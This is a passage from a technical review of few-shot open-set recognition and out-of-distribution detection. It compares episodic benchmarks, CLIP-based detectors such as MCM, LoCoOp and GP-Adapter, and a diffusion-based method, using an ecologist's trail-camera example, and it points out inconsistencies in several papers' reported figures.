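Each episode has five known classes, with one or five labelled images per class, and 150 queries, half of them from five unknown classes. Boudiaf and colleagues ran most of the methods on features from the same ResNet-12, which was trained on the base classes and then frozen. They tuned each method's settings on MiniImageNet's validation classes and used the same settings for every other dataset.

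Before running any method, they centred and normalised the features:

f′(x) = (f(x) − v) / ‖f(x) − v‖.

The vector v is the average feature vector of the base images for methods that process one query at a time, and of the episode's support and query images for methods that use the whole batch. A ResNet's features are usually zero or positive, so the vectors of all images point in broadly the same direction. Subtracting v removes this shared part, and dividing the result by its length leaves only the direction in which an image differs from the average.

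Boudiaf and colleagues found that centring benefited all the methods. In *Model-Agnostic Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2022), Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues had measured its effect on an earlier method of theirs, using one-shot episodes from tieredImageNet. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is 50% for guessing in these episodes. AUPR was 72.5% without centring, 77.1% with the base average and 78.7% with the episode average. This difference is larger than the gap between many competing detectors.

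The main results are below, as AUROC in percent. An asterisk marks scores that Boudiaf and colleagues copied from other papers, so those methods may have used different preprocessing.

| Method | MiniImageNet, 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot with MSP | 64.99 | 70.61 | 69.78 | 77.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.86 | 76.22 | 73.97 | 80.22 |
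| OpenMax | 71.34 | 77.42 | 72.40 | 77.91 |
| PEELER* | 60.57 | 67.35 | 65.20 | 73.27 |
| SnaTCHer | 70.10 | 76.57 | 74.02 | 81.90 |
| TANE-G* | 72.41 | 79.85 | 73.53 | 81.54 |
| TIM (uses the batch) | 62.46 | 67.19 | 68.08 | 74.67 |
| LaplacianShot (uses the batch) | 53.13 | 57.17 | 57.82 | 63.75 |
| OSLO (uses the batch) | 74.92 | 82.59 | 79.06 | 86.92 |

According to the table's source, the copied scores come from the original papers, but this seems wrong for PEELER. Liu and colleagues reported 69.85% for five-shot MiniImageNet, not 67.35%, and the 2022 paper attributes its PEELER figures to the paper that introduced SnaTCHer.

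### How the methods score a query

SimpleShot is a prototype classifier that uses the centred and normalised features. Its ID score is MSP.

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the query to its k-th nearest support image. With k = 1, this is the distance to the most similar labelled image. The detector doesn't need to estimate a covariance matrix or even a class centre.

OpenMax, from 2016, records how far each class's training examples lie from the class mean and fits a distribution to the largest of those distances. If a query is unusually far from a class, OpenMax lowers that class's logit and moves the difference to an extra logit for "unknown". A softmax over all the logits then gives the probability that the query is unknown. The original method has no distances to fit when a class has only one example, and Boudiaf and colleagues used an adapted version.

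*Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency* introduces SnaTCHer, which replaces a class prototype with the query, applies FEAT's adjustment to the prototypes and measures how much the result changes. Replacing the badger prototype with a badger query should have little effect, while replacing it with a boar should change the whole set.

TANE uses an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each input, to generate a negative prototype for the episode. This prototype represents what lies outside the known classes. If a query matches it better than the ordinary prototypes, the query probably belongs to an unknown class.

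The choice of score can make a large difference to AUROC. FEAT with MSP has an AUROC of 53.25% on five-shot MiniImageNet, barely above chance. SnaTCHer reaches 76.57%, almost certainly with the same classifier, since its classification accuracy is identical to FEAT's in all four settings.

FEAT's result may be partly due to rounding. The benchmark also reports precision at 90% recall, which is the share of rejected queries that are unknown when the threshold catches 90% of the unknowns. For FEAT, this is exactly 50.00% in every setting, which is what you get by rejecting everything. That would happen if many of its softmax probabilities were so close to 1 that the computer stored them as exactly 1, leaving no way to rank those queries.

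### Distance keeps what softmax discards

In the one-shot episodes, each prototype is a single support image, so SimpleShot and nearest neighbours start from the same five distances. Nearest neighbours uses one of these distances directly, while MSP uses only the differences between them, as the badger example showed. On MiniImageNet, nearest neighbours has an AUROC of 70.9%, compared with 65.0% for MSP. The network, the preprocessing and the support images are the same, so the gap comes from how the two scores use the distances.

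Mehta and colleagues were right that elaborate detectors can lose to a simple one when examples are scarce, but MSP was probably not the best simple detector to compare against. The only distance-based detector they tested was Mahalanobis distance, which relies on an unreliable covariance matrix. On five-shot MiniImageNet, nearest neighbours scores 76.2% here with no training for rejection, while HyperMix scored 75.0% in their tests. The protocols differ, so this doesn't show that nearest neighbours is better, but it makes HyperMix's gain over MSP look less impressive.

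The result seems to conflict with the test on ImageNet-OOD by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, where nearest neighbours scored 20 points below MSP. One likely reason is that their classifier had trained on more than a million labelled images of the known classes, so its final layer had learned which features matter for those classes, which raw distances don't reflect. A prototype classifier in an episode calculates its probabilities from the distances, so the probabilities can't add any information.

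Other simple, old outlier detectors did not all work as well as nearest neighbours. On five-shot MiniImageNet, a detector based on principal component analysis came close, at 75.2%. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the support images, scored 68.5%. Isolation forest, which flags points that random splits separate quickly, scored 62.8%, and a method based on each feature's distribution scored 51.6%.

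The evidence supports the view that specialised training added little to adapted standard methods. OpenMax predates few-shot rejection, yet it beats SnaTCHer on MiniImageNet and trails it on tieredImageNet. Boudiaf and colleagues go too far in saying that a SimpleShot classifier with a nearest-neighbour detector outperforms all specialised open-set methods. Their claim refers to an average over five one-shot tests, in which OpenMax trailed the combination by 1.2 points of AUROC and SnaTCHer trailed it by 0.2. TANE wasn't part of that comparison, and with five examples per class on MiniImageNet, OpenMax, SnaTCHer and TANE-G all score higher than nearest neighbours.

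Three of those five tests applied a network trained on tieredImageNet to birds, fungi and aircraft models, where the nearest-neighbour detector reached 66.4%, 59.4% and 56.2%. The features are a large part of the problem. The 2022 paper computed each class's centre from all the available images of the class, not just a few, and counted how often an image from outside the class lay closer to the centre than one from inside it. With a ResNet-12 on MiniImageNet, this happened 0.9% of the time for base classes and 5.6% for novel ones. With three networks trained on ImageNet and tested on aircraft, it happened 17% to 22% of the time.

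These percentages convert directly to AUROC. A detector given the exact centre of a single class would have an AUROC of 94.4% on MiniImageNet's novel classes but only about 80% on aircraft. Real episodes are harder because the detector has only a few examples of each class, and because an unknown image can be accepted if it resembles any one of five known classes.

### Specialised training that does help

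Two newer studies are more favourable to specialised methods. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) tested three additions to its two video models, SAFSAR and STRM. The best was a feature-residual discriminator (FR-Disc), a small network that takes the difference between the query's features and those of the closest known class. It learns from base classes to tell known queries from unknown ones. Unlike nearest neighbours, which reduces this difference to a single distance, FR-Disc can learn which kinds of difference matter more.

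With five examples per class, the AUROC figures are:

| Dataset | SAFSAR, maximum logit | SAFSAR, FR-Disc | STRM, MSP | STRM, FR-Disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 | 71.5 | 76.6 | 58.9 | 75.7 |
| SSv2 | 77.1 | 81.6 | 61.9 | 70.8 |
| NTURGBD | 91.4 | 94.3 | 74.7 | 92.3 |
| HMDB51 | 81.8 | 87.9 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
| UCF101 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 86.8 | 93.6 |

FR-Disc improves on the baseline by 1 to 6 points with SAFSAR and by 7 to 18 with STRM. The two models differ in many ways, but part of the gap could be because STRM's baseline is MSP, while SAFSAR's is the maximum logit. The study has no nearest-neighbour baseline, so we can't tell how much of STRM's gain one would have achieved.

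Some of the gain also comes from better features. FR-Disc raised SAFSAR's five-shot classification accuracy on HMDB51 from 79.7% to 85.2%. With the other techniques, SAFSAR overfitted on HMDB51 and UCF101, so the researchers stopped training early, which they didn't need to do with FR-Disc.

The other two additions were less reliable. Training on unknown clips with uniform labels, much like outlier exposure, changed SAFSAR's five-shot AUROC by −0.3 to +3.1 points and raised STRM's by 2 to 11. Learning one extra prototype for everything unknown raised SAFSAR's AUROC by 4 points on Diving48 but lowered it by 16 on UCF101. This fits Liu and colleagues' objection that unknown inputs needn't have anything in common. But on HMDB51 the extra prototype gave STRM an AUROC of 78.9%, higher than FR-Disc's, so the study's statement that FR-Disc always does best isn't quite right.

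For still images, Yu and colleagues report an AUROC of 84.6% on five-shot MiniImageNet, higher than OSLO's. Their method generates features for imaginary unseen classes during training. It works in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has more room further from the centre and so suits categories that branch into subcategories. In the same comparison, the energy method of Wang and colleagues scores 82.3%. Specialised training therefore seems to have improved since PEELER and SnaTCHer. These scores are 6 to 8 points above nearest neighbours in the earlier benchmark.

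But the improvement disappears on CIFAR-FS, where Yu and colleagues' method scores 82.96% with five examples per class and FEAT with a plain entropy score reaches 82.88%, far above its 63% on MiniImageNet. If the MiniImageNet version of FEAT produces many probabilities of almost exactly 1, entropy would produce the same ties as MSP, and the baseline would look weaker than it should. Testing a nearest-neighbour score on both datasets would help to settle this.

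### What unlabelled queries can add, and how they can mislead

All the successful detectors so far can handle each query separately. A transductive method instead analyses the whole batch of queries before giving any answers. Suppose the ecologist has five labelled badger photographs and a memory card with hundreds of unlabelled ones. If some of the unlabelled photographs clearly show badgers, they can help locate the centre of the class.

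Most such methods assume that every query belongs to a known class. TIM, for example, adjusts the prototypes to make the classifier more confident about each query while keeping its predictions spread across the classes. This is sensible when every photograph shows one of the five animals, but if one shows a boar, TIM still makes the classifier more confident that it is a badger, a fox or another known animal.

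This pressure can be stronger on unknown queries than on known ones. With two classes, entropy falls at a rate of z · p(1 − p) as the gap z between the logits grows, where p is the larger probability. The rate is 0.05 when p is 99% but 0.22 when p is 80%. Boudiaf and colleagues' 2022 paper found that unknown queries usually start in the region where the pressure is strongest, even though TIM should leave them alone.

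LaplacianShot encourages queries that lie close together to take the same label. If 15 boar photographs form a cluster and most of them look slightly more like badgers than like anything else, this makes the method more likely to label them all "badger".

LaplacianShot and TIM still improve classification. In one-shot MiniImageNet episodes, LaplacianShot classifies 70.6% of the known queries correctly, compared with 65.9% for SimpleShot. But with five examples per class, its AUROC for rejecting unknown queries is 57.2%, while TIM's is 67.2% and SimpleShot's is 70.6%. All three use MSP as the score, so the methods that use the batch have made the classifier nearly as confident on unknown queries as on known ones.

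### OSLO's three updates

OSLO, the method that Boudiaf and colleagues propose, gives each query a weight for how likely it is to be known. It treats each known class as a round Gaussian cloud centred on its prototype. Leaving out constants, the log-likelihood of image x under class n is ℓₙ(x) = −½‖f(x) − cₙ‖². Starting from the support images, OSLO repeats three updates:

1. Inlier weight: w(x) = σ((1/a) · Σₙ q(n | x) · ℓₙ(x)). The weight is high if the query lies close to the classes it currently seems to belong to. Here σ is the sigmoid function.
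2. Class assignment: q(n | x) is proportional to exp((w(x)/t) · ℓₙ(x)). A query with a weight near 0 gets almost equal shares of every class, so OSLO doesn't become confident about it.
3. Prototype: cₙ = Σ w(x) · q(n | x) · f(x) / Σ w(x) · q(n | x), summing over support and query images. Each image pulls on the prototype in proportion to its weight and its share of the class.

The constants a and t control how sharp the first two updates are. Support images keep a weight of 1 and their given labels. The final w(x) is the ID score.

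The weight limits how much unknown queries distort a prototype. Suppose the badger prototype is an average of five labelled badgers, 15 badger queries and 15 boar queries. If all of them counted equally, the boars would supply 43% of the average. If the labelled badgers had a weight of 1, the badger queries 0.8 and the boar queries 0.2, the boars would supply 15%.

Boudiaf and colleagues tested this on one-shot MiniImageNet. After the first update, OSLO's AUROC was 71.8%, about the same as that of nearest neighbours. Running all the updates raised it to 74.9%. Running them without the inlier weight lowered it to 65.0%, because the prototypes then moved towards the unknown queries. Classification accuracy was 71.7% with the weight and 69.4% without it.

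The benchmark omits the closest competitor, the group's own earlier method, OSTIM. OSTIM extends TIM with a sixth class, "unknown", whose logit is minus the average of the logits of the five known classes. In the 2022 paper, OSTIM had an AUROC on MiniImageNet of 83.8% with five examples per class, slightly above OSLO's 82.6%, and 74.3% with one example per class, slightly below OSLO's.

Centring gives some justification for OSTIM's definition of "unknown", which otherwise looks arbitrary. Subtracting the episode's average makes the feature vectors sum to zero, so the known and unknown groups point in opposite directions on average (only approximately, once every vector is scaled to length 1). The opposite of the known prototypes is then a fair guess at where the unknown queries are. The guess gets worse when unknown queries are rare, because the average then lies close to the centre of the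 known images and their prototypes nearly cancel out.

### The queries have to arrive together

OSLO needs a reasonably large batch. With only one query from each known class and five unknown ones, its performance is close to that of SimpleShot with nearest neighbours. If alerts have to be sent immediately, there is no batch to use. The result for each photograph also depends on the others in its batch, so the same photograph of a boar might be accepted in one batch and rejected in another.

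Results also depend on which classes the unknown queries come from. In the standard test, the 75 unknown queries come from five classes, with 15 images each. The appendix to *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning* reports a test that instead draws them from all the remaining test classes. OSLO's AUROC fell but was still the highest of the methods tested.

Some applications naturally provide a batch of queries. In *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation*, Pereira, dos Santos and Najman (2026) classify the ground cover in images that record up to hundreds of wavelengths for each pixel. An expert labels a few pixels, and the rest of the image is a large unlabelled query set. Their method learns features without labels, groups neighbouring pixels into small regions and spreads the known labels between nearby regions with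 similar features. They report that it matches or beats fully supervised methods on three datasets, including when some of the ground cover is unknown.

### The gain depends on how many queries are unknown

*EOL* (Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2024) improves on OSTIM by separating the choice between known and unknown from the choice of class. OSTIM favours predictions spread evenly over six answers, one of which is "unknown", so it favours labelling 25 of 150 queries unknown when 75 really are. EOL weights the terms of its loss using a setting, b, for the expected share of unknown queries. It scores queries with a sigmoid of the energy score. (The printed formula has the wrong sign, since it would make a query less likely to be known the more it resembled the known classes.) EOL also learns a scale and a shift for each class's logit while it adapts to the batch.

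On the standard five-shot MiniImageNet test, EOL reaches an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with 83.8% for OSTIM, 82.6% for OSLO and 76.2% for nearest neighbours. Ochal and colleagues then changed the share of unknown queries, keeping the total at 150. Nearest neighbours judges each query separately, so its AUROC hardly changes. Its precision at the other two shares isn't reported, but we can estimate it from the balanced result:

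| Unknown share of queries | EOL, AUROC | Nearest neighbours, AUROC | EOL, precision at 90% recall | Nearest neighbours, precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.9 | 76.2 | 27% | about 28% |
| 50% | 87.4 | 76.2 | 73% | 61% |
| 80% | 89.8 | 76.2 | 94% | about 86% |

The estimates are probably close, because averaging them with the balanced figure gives 59%, the same average Ochal and colleagues report for nearest neighbours across the three settings.

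When half the queries are unknown, EOL's AUROC is 11 points higher than that of nearest neighbours. When 20% are unknown, the lead is less than 2 points, and EOL has no advantage in precision. If you set either detector to catch 90% of the unknown queries at this lower share, nearly three quarters of the images it rejects will be known ones. Without the learned scale and shift, EOL's AUROC at 20% is 74.7%, below that of nearest neighbours.

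EOL also works best when b suits the share of unknowns in the batch. The best values were about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, so users need a rough idea of how many unknowns to expect. Ochal and colleagues suggest estimating b from the queries as future work. If only one photograph in fifty shows an unlisted animal, a batch of 150 contains about three. None of these experiments used a share that low, but the trend suggests that the ecologist should start with nearest neighbours.

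## Does a large pretrained model remove the difficulty?

Most of the networks in the episodic tests learned from 64 base classes. The ecologist would now more likely download a large model such as CLIP, whose training data almost certainly included photographs of foxes, badgers and boars. CLIP can reject images from unrelated datasets fairly well with no labelled examples. Adding up to 16 examples per class typically raises AUROC by one to three points. The evidence for any gain is much weaker when the unknown images resemble the known classes, and in one such comparison training on the examples made the detector worse.

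### A class name can replace the labelled examples

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training moves each photograph's vector closer to its caption's vector. To classify a photograph, the ecologist writes "a photo of a fox", "a photo of a badger" and so on, and picks the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's, so the text vectors serve as prototypes.

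Maximum concept matching (MCM), a detector from 2022, turns these similarities into an ID score:

s(x) = maxₙ exp(cos(f(x), tₙ)/T) / Σₘ exp(cos(f(x), tₘ)/T).

Here tₙ is the text vector for class n, and the temperature T is usually 1. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that MCM and maximum softmax probability (MSP) compute their scores in the same way. MCM, the simple baseline for CLIP, is therefore MSP with class names in place of a trained classifier.

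MCM also shares a weakness of MSP, in that its score doesn't change when the values for all the classes fall by the same amount. Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19 to the five animal names. Its score is 21.6%, barely above the minimum of 20%, because cosine similarities differ so little. If all five similarities fell by 0.10, the score would still be 21.6%. In this narrow range, MCM ranks photographs almost exactly by how far the best similarity exceeds the average, as ODIN does at a very high temperature.

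Liang and colleagues propose LogitGap, which measures the average gap between the largest logit and the others. When computed over all the classes, it gives nearly the same ranking as MCM at T = 1, so any real improvement has to come from the method's second step, which keeps only the classes with the highest logits. That step makes sense with 1,000 classes, most of them unrelated to a given photograph, but with five animal classes there is little to discard.

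Another variant, GL-MCM, divides the image into patches, computes the same kind of score for each patch, and adds the highest patch score to the score for the whole image. This helps when a known object fills only a small part of the image, as badgers often do in trail camera photos.

*GP-Adapter* reports a comparison with ImageNet-1k as the known classes and iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as the unknown images. MCM averages 90.8% AUROC, and MSP on a classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet averages 80.6%. Both use the same formula, but MCM, which had no ImageNet labels, scores about 10 points higher.

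### Fine-tuning on a few images can damage the features

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied this damage in a pretrained vision transformer with no text encoder. They adapted it to the known classes in four ways:

- Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network.
- Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new output layer.
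- Adapter tuning inserts small trainable modules into each layer and freezes everything else.
- Visual prompt tuning adds ten trainable vectors to the input of each layer and also freezes the rest.

The table shows AUROC in percent for ImageNet-1k, averaged over the same four sets of unknown images, with energy as the score:

| Images per class | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Adapters | Visual prompts |
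|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.1 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| 4 | 78.9 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| 8 | 86.2 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| All | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 90.2 |

Full fine-tuning is 22 points worse with two images per class than with the whole training set, while linear probing is only 4 points worse. The effect of having so few images depends heavily on how much of the network is trained on them.

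Dong and colleagues conclude that adapters and visual prompts are better than both full fine-tuning and linear probing. Their ImageNet results support the claim about full fine-tuning, but not the one about linear probing. With two images per class, linear probing, the simplest of these methods, has the highest AUROC for five of the six scores they tested, though its lead over visual prompts is at most half a point.

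Full fine-tuning may lose general knowledge that the pretrained network needs for rejection. The best evidence for this comes from nearest-neighbour scoring, which uses the features directly. With two images per class, it reaches 85.9% on the frozen features and 76.0% on the fine-tuned ones. But the order reverses at 16 images per class, and with all the data it reaches 90.4% on the fine-tuned features and 85.4% on the frozen ones. So fine-tuning doesn't always harm rejection, but two images per class are too few to guide changes to the whole network.

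More images did nothing for the frozen features themselves. Their nearest-neighbour AUROC stayed between 85% and 87% at every training size.

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose combining the fine-tuned features with the original ones. They report that this improves detection for full fine-tuning, adapters and visual prompts.

With linear probing, MSP is the weakest of the five classifier-based scores at every training size, 1 to 2 points below energy. The gap is wider on Food-101, a dataset of 101 dishes. With two photographs per dish, MSP reaches 96.6%, energy 99.6% and nearest neighbours on the frozen features 99.7%. A good pretrained network nearly solves the problem when the outliers are this obvious, which is close to the situation of a food classifier that has to reject selfies.

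### LoCoOp: the background as an outlier

Most few-shot work on CLIP keeps both of the model's networks frozen and learns a better prompt. CoOp, an earlier method for classification, does this by replacing the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors and keeping the class name after them. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors so that the few labelled images match their own class names.

*LoCoOp* adds its background outliers to CoOp in three steps:

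1. Divide each training photograph into patches, 196 of them for the usual version of CLIP, and compare every patch with all the class names.
2. Treat a patch as background if the photograph's true class isn't among its closest matches. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cut-off is the top 200.
3. Train the prompt to classify the whole photograph correctly, and to spread the class probabilities of the background patches as evenly as possible.

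The last step uses the same entropy loss as PEELER but applies it to pieces of the known images instead of unused base classes. Several later methods also separate foreground from background.

But the split depends on having many class names. With only five animals, the rule might have to accept a patch as foreground whenever "badger" is among its top two matches. If a patch of trees matched the five names in a random order, it would be counted as part of the badger 40% of the time.

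*Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* introduces FoBoR, which changes how LoCoOp treats background and foreground patches. It suppresses a background patch more strongly if CLIP's attention links it closely to the whole image, because a common background, such as the grass behind most dogs, is more likely to mislead the model than an unusual one. In the foreground, it finds the patches most similar to a confusable class, such as a husky's wolf-like ears, and trains the model to be less certain about them.

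Here is how both methods compare with zero-shot CLIP when all of them use the GL-MCM score (AUROC in percent):

| Detector | Images per class | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 96.7 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 83.6 | 90.8 |
| LoCoOp | 1 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| LoCoOp with FoBoR | 1 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 91.5 | 88.2 | 92.2 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 92.7 |
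| LoCoOp with FoBoR | 16 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

With one image per class, LoCoOp performs as well as the zero-shot detector. With 16, it scores 2 points higher, and FoBoR adds another half point.

The averages don't show that all the gains are on SUN, Places and Textures. This pattern fits how LoCoOp works, because SUN and Places contain scenes and Textures contains surfaces, so their images look much like the background patches that LoCoOp trains on. On iNaturalist, which has plants and animals, the labelled images didn't help, and the zero-shot detector beats every trained version in the table. Of the four sets, iNaturalist is the most relevant to an ecologist whose unknown images show unlisted animals.

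FoBoR's ablation also supports this conclusion. With one image per class, the background step alone raises LoCoOp's average by 0.8 points, while the step for confusable foregrounds, which targets look-alikes, raises it by 0.1.

The paper also says that all few-shot methods outperform the zero-shot ones, which is wrong when there is only one image per class. When each method accepts 95% of known images, zero-shot GL-MCM accepts 35.5% of unknown ones, CoOp with the GL-MCM score accepts 39.1%, and SCT, another method that uses background patches, accepts 38.7%.

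### GP-Adapter puts distance back into the score

*GP-Adapter* leaves CLIP and the prompts alone and needs no gradient descent. For each class, it fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value for any input together with a variance that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. Every support image of the class gets a target value of 1. Close to those images, the prediction is near 1 and the variance is small. Further away, the prediction falls and the variance grows. With a single support image at distance d from the query, the variance is

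v = 1 − exp(−d²/θ²),

where θ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades.

A second Gaussian process does the same for the text prompts, and the method averages the two predictions for each class. It then computes MSP from these averages and multiplies it by

1 + (v_max − v_min)/(v_max + v_min),

where v_max and v_min are the largest and smallest variances over the classes. A badger close to the labelled badgers has a small variance for one class and large variances for the rest, so the factor is high. A photograph far from every labelled image has large variances throughout, and the factor stays near 1. The adjustment restores the absolute distance that the softmax discards, which is also what gives nearest-neighbour scoring its advantage in episodes.

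With 16 images per class, GP-Adapter averages 92.1% on the four standard sets, compared with 90.8% for MCM. With one, two or four images, it performs about as well as MCM, and it is consistently better only with eight or more. GL-MCM is a stronger baseline. When both methods are set to accept 95% of known images, GP-Adapter accepts 36.0% of unknown ones, while GL-MCM accepts 35.5% without using any labelled images.

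Even with 16 examples, the images contribute only 15% of the averaged prediction and the class names contribute the other 85%. The 15% weight was the best of the four the paper tested, which ranged from 5% to 20%, so a class name seems to give CLIP far more information than a handful of photographs does.

Combining the method with LoCoOp's learned prompts raises the average to 93.6%, compared with 92.9% for LoCoOp alone. This gain depends on a cap that stops θ from fitting the few examples too closely, and without it the combination also scores 92.9%. With a smaller version of CLIP, GP-Adapter on its own beats MCM by only 0.6 points.

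Labelled images help classify the known classes. CLIP classifies 68.5% of ImageNet correctly with no examples, and CoOp and LoCoOp reach about 72% with 16 per class. One image per class may not be enough even to improve classification, since *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists accuracies of 66% to 68% for its one-shot methods.

### On harder unknowns, training made the detector worse

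The four standard sets are mostly far-OOD. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests how LoCoOp performs when the unknown images are closer to the known classes. ImageNet-10 has ten classes, including a Siamese cat and a Swiss mountain dog, and ImageNet-20 has 20 related ones, including an Arctic fox and a timber wolf. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes easily confused with those of ImageNet-1k, and NINCO has 5,879 images from 64 classes that don't overlap with ImageNet-1k. The fifth set, OpenImage-O, is the only far-OOD one.

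GOOD, the paper's own method, adds a penalty to LoCoOp for moving its outputs away from those of zero-shot CLIP. The penalty is stronger for images on which zero-shot CLIP is confident. All three detectors use the MCM score, and the figures are AUROC in percent:

| Known classes | Unknown images | Zero-shot MCM | LoCoOp | GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 98.86 | 92.75 | 98.60 |
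| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 97.68 | 92.34 | 97.66 |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard | 64.41 | 63.16 | 64.41 |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO | 74.10 | 69.19 | 74.10 |
| ImageNet-1k | OpenImage-O | 91.84 | 90.73 | 91.84 |

LoCoOp does worse than the zero-shot detector on every set, by 1 to 6 points. On ImageNet-10, the share of unknown images it accepts at 95% ID acceptance rises from 5.6% to 28.2%. The paper attributes this to the few training images distorting the pretrained model's outputs, which agrees with what Dong and colleagues found for full fine-tuning.

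Part of the loss on the two small sets may come from poor settings. The researchers lowered the background cut-off from the top 200 classes to the top 2. They also mention that one-shot training with LoCoOp's original settings failed to converge on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes tested against the standard unknowns. Other runs of LoCoOp on ImageNet-100 beat MCM. *GP-Adapter* lists 97.0% for LoCoOp and 94.5% for MCM.

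GOOD's results in this table are less informative than they look. On the three ImageNet-1k tests, its AUROC equals MCM's to two decimal places, so the model used for these harder tests seems to have barely changed from zero-shot CLIP. Training clearly changed the model in the Textures experiment, where 16-shot GOOD differs from MCM by 5 points. A penalty strong enough to keep the model so close to zero-shot CLIP will prevent damage, but it also prevents the model from learning anything from the labelled images.

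The paper's main table also understates the averages of two competing methods, which makes GOOD look better by comparison. The table lists MCM's average on the standard sets as 90.16%, but its four columns average 90.76%. It lists one-shot LoCoOp with the GL-MCM score at 91.06%, but those columns average 92.06%. With the corrected LoCoOp average, LoCoOp and GOOD tie in AUROC at one image per class, although GOOD accepts fewer unknown images (31.2% against 34.5%). With 16 images per class, LoCoOp is slightly ahead in AUROC.

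The corrected 92.1% for one-shot LoCoOp is also 1.1 points higher than the 91.0% given for the same method, score and test sets in FoBoR's comparison. FoBoR's one-shot improvement over LoCoOp is 1.2 points, so a different set of training runs can change the result almost as much as the new method does.

FoBoR's near-OOD results are even harder to reconcile with GOOD's. FoBoR reports that LoCoOp averages 81.0% on SSB-hard, NINCO and a third set, ImageNet-O. If LoCoOp scored 63% and 69% on the first two, as in the table above, a perfect score on ImageNet-O would bring the average to only 77.5%. FoBoR's experiments mostly use GL-MCM, which does better than MCM on these sets. But even with GOOD's GL-MCM results of 68% and 76%, LoCoOp would need 98.7% on ImageNet-O to average 81.0%. Either the papers used different set-ups or at least one of them contains a mistake.

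FoBoR's near-OOD comparison has no zero-shot row, so it can't be used to check the finding that LoCoOp scores below MCM. It does show that the refinements add little, since applying FoBoR to LoCoOp and two similar methods raises near-OOD AUROC by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The evidence that LoCoOp does worse than zero-shot CLIP on near-OOD images therefore comes from one paper with some errors, though the gaps on ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 and NINCO are too large to attribute to noise.

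In the zero-shot column, MCM's AUROC is 98.9% with ten known classes but only 64.4% on SSB-hard. SSB-hard's 980 classes were deliberately chosen to be difficult, but the number of known classes must matter too. An unknown object nearly always closely resembles something in a list of 1,000 names, whereas a timber wolf resembles few of ten assorted animals and vehicles. This is good news for the ecologist, whose five common animals should be closer to the ten-class case, provided no unlisted species closely resembles a listed one.

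### Names of unknown classes, and two numbers from a diffusion model

AMCN, a method by Fang and colleagues, learns prompts for unknown classes and takes some of the names in those prompts from other datasets. If the known classes are those of CIFAR-10, for example, it can borrow "chair" from CIFAR-100. The ecologist could similarly list other animals that live in the wood, which requires no photographs. The list would be very useful if it included "wild boar".

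Fang and colleagues report that AMCN outperforms the leading few-shot methods. Measuring what the labelled images contribute would require comparing AMCN with a zero-shot detector that uses the same list of names for classes outside the known set, since MCM uses only the names of the known classes.

AMCN computes its threshold for each class from the scores of that class's K training images:

P = λμ + (1 − λ)σ,

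where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. (As printed, the rule rejects images that score above the threshold, which contradicts the method's own update step and is presumably a slip.) The formula for σ divides by K − 1, so it is undefined for one image per class. With five images, σ has a standard error of about 35% if the scores follow a bell curve. Five photographs therefore say little about how much the thresholds for hares and badgers should differ.

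In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) don't use class names. They use a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, trained only on small photographs of faces. They add noise to each new image at ten levels and have the network predict the noise. They then compute two numbers from the predictions, the total squared size of the predicted noise and the total squared change in it from one level to the next. Both numbers tend to be larger for images unfamiliar to the network.

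The detector compares a query with 80 to 150 unlabelled images of the new task, using a smoothed version of the distance to the nearest one:

s(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/T).

Here dᵢ is the distance from the query to reference image i in the two-dimensional space, T is 0.5, and a high score means OOD. With only two dimensions, a hundred points can cover the known region reasonably well.

Over 12 pairs of datasets, the average AUROC is 93.7%, slightly above the 93.1% of DiffPath, the best of the methods that use the full training data. But 11 of the pairs are far-OOD, such as faces against digits. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the one near-OOD pair, the method's AUROC is 54.7%, close to chance. (A later passage of the paper gives 77.4% for the same pair, but its tables and its discussion of failures support the lower figure.)

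A different scoring rule wouldn't fix this. Li and colleagues also tried nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and a density model on a version of the same features, and none exceeded 59.3% on that pair. The features apparently separate faces from digits but not one kind of object from another. A hundred reference images can't supply the missing information or give the ecologist a way to tell a badger from a fox. The comparison also leaves out zero-shot CLIP, which needs no reference images.

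### Better features can make wrong answers more confident

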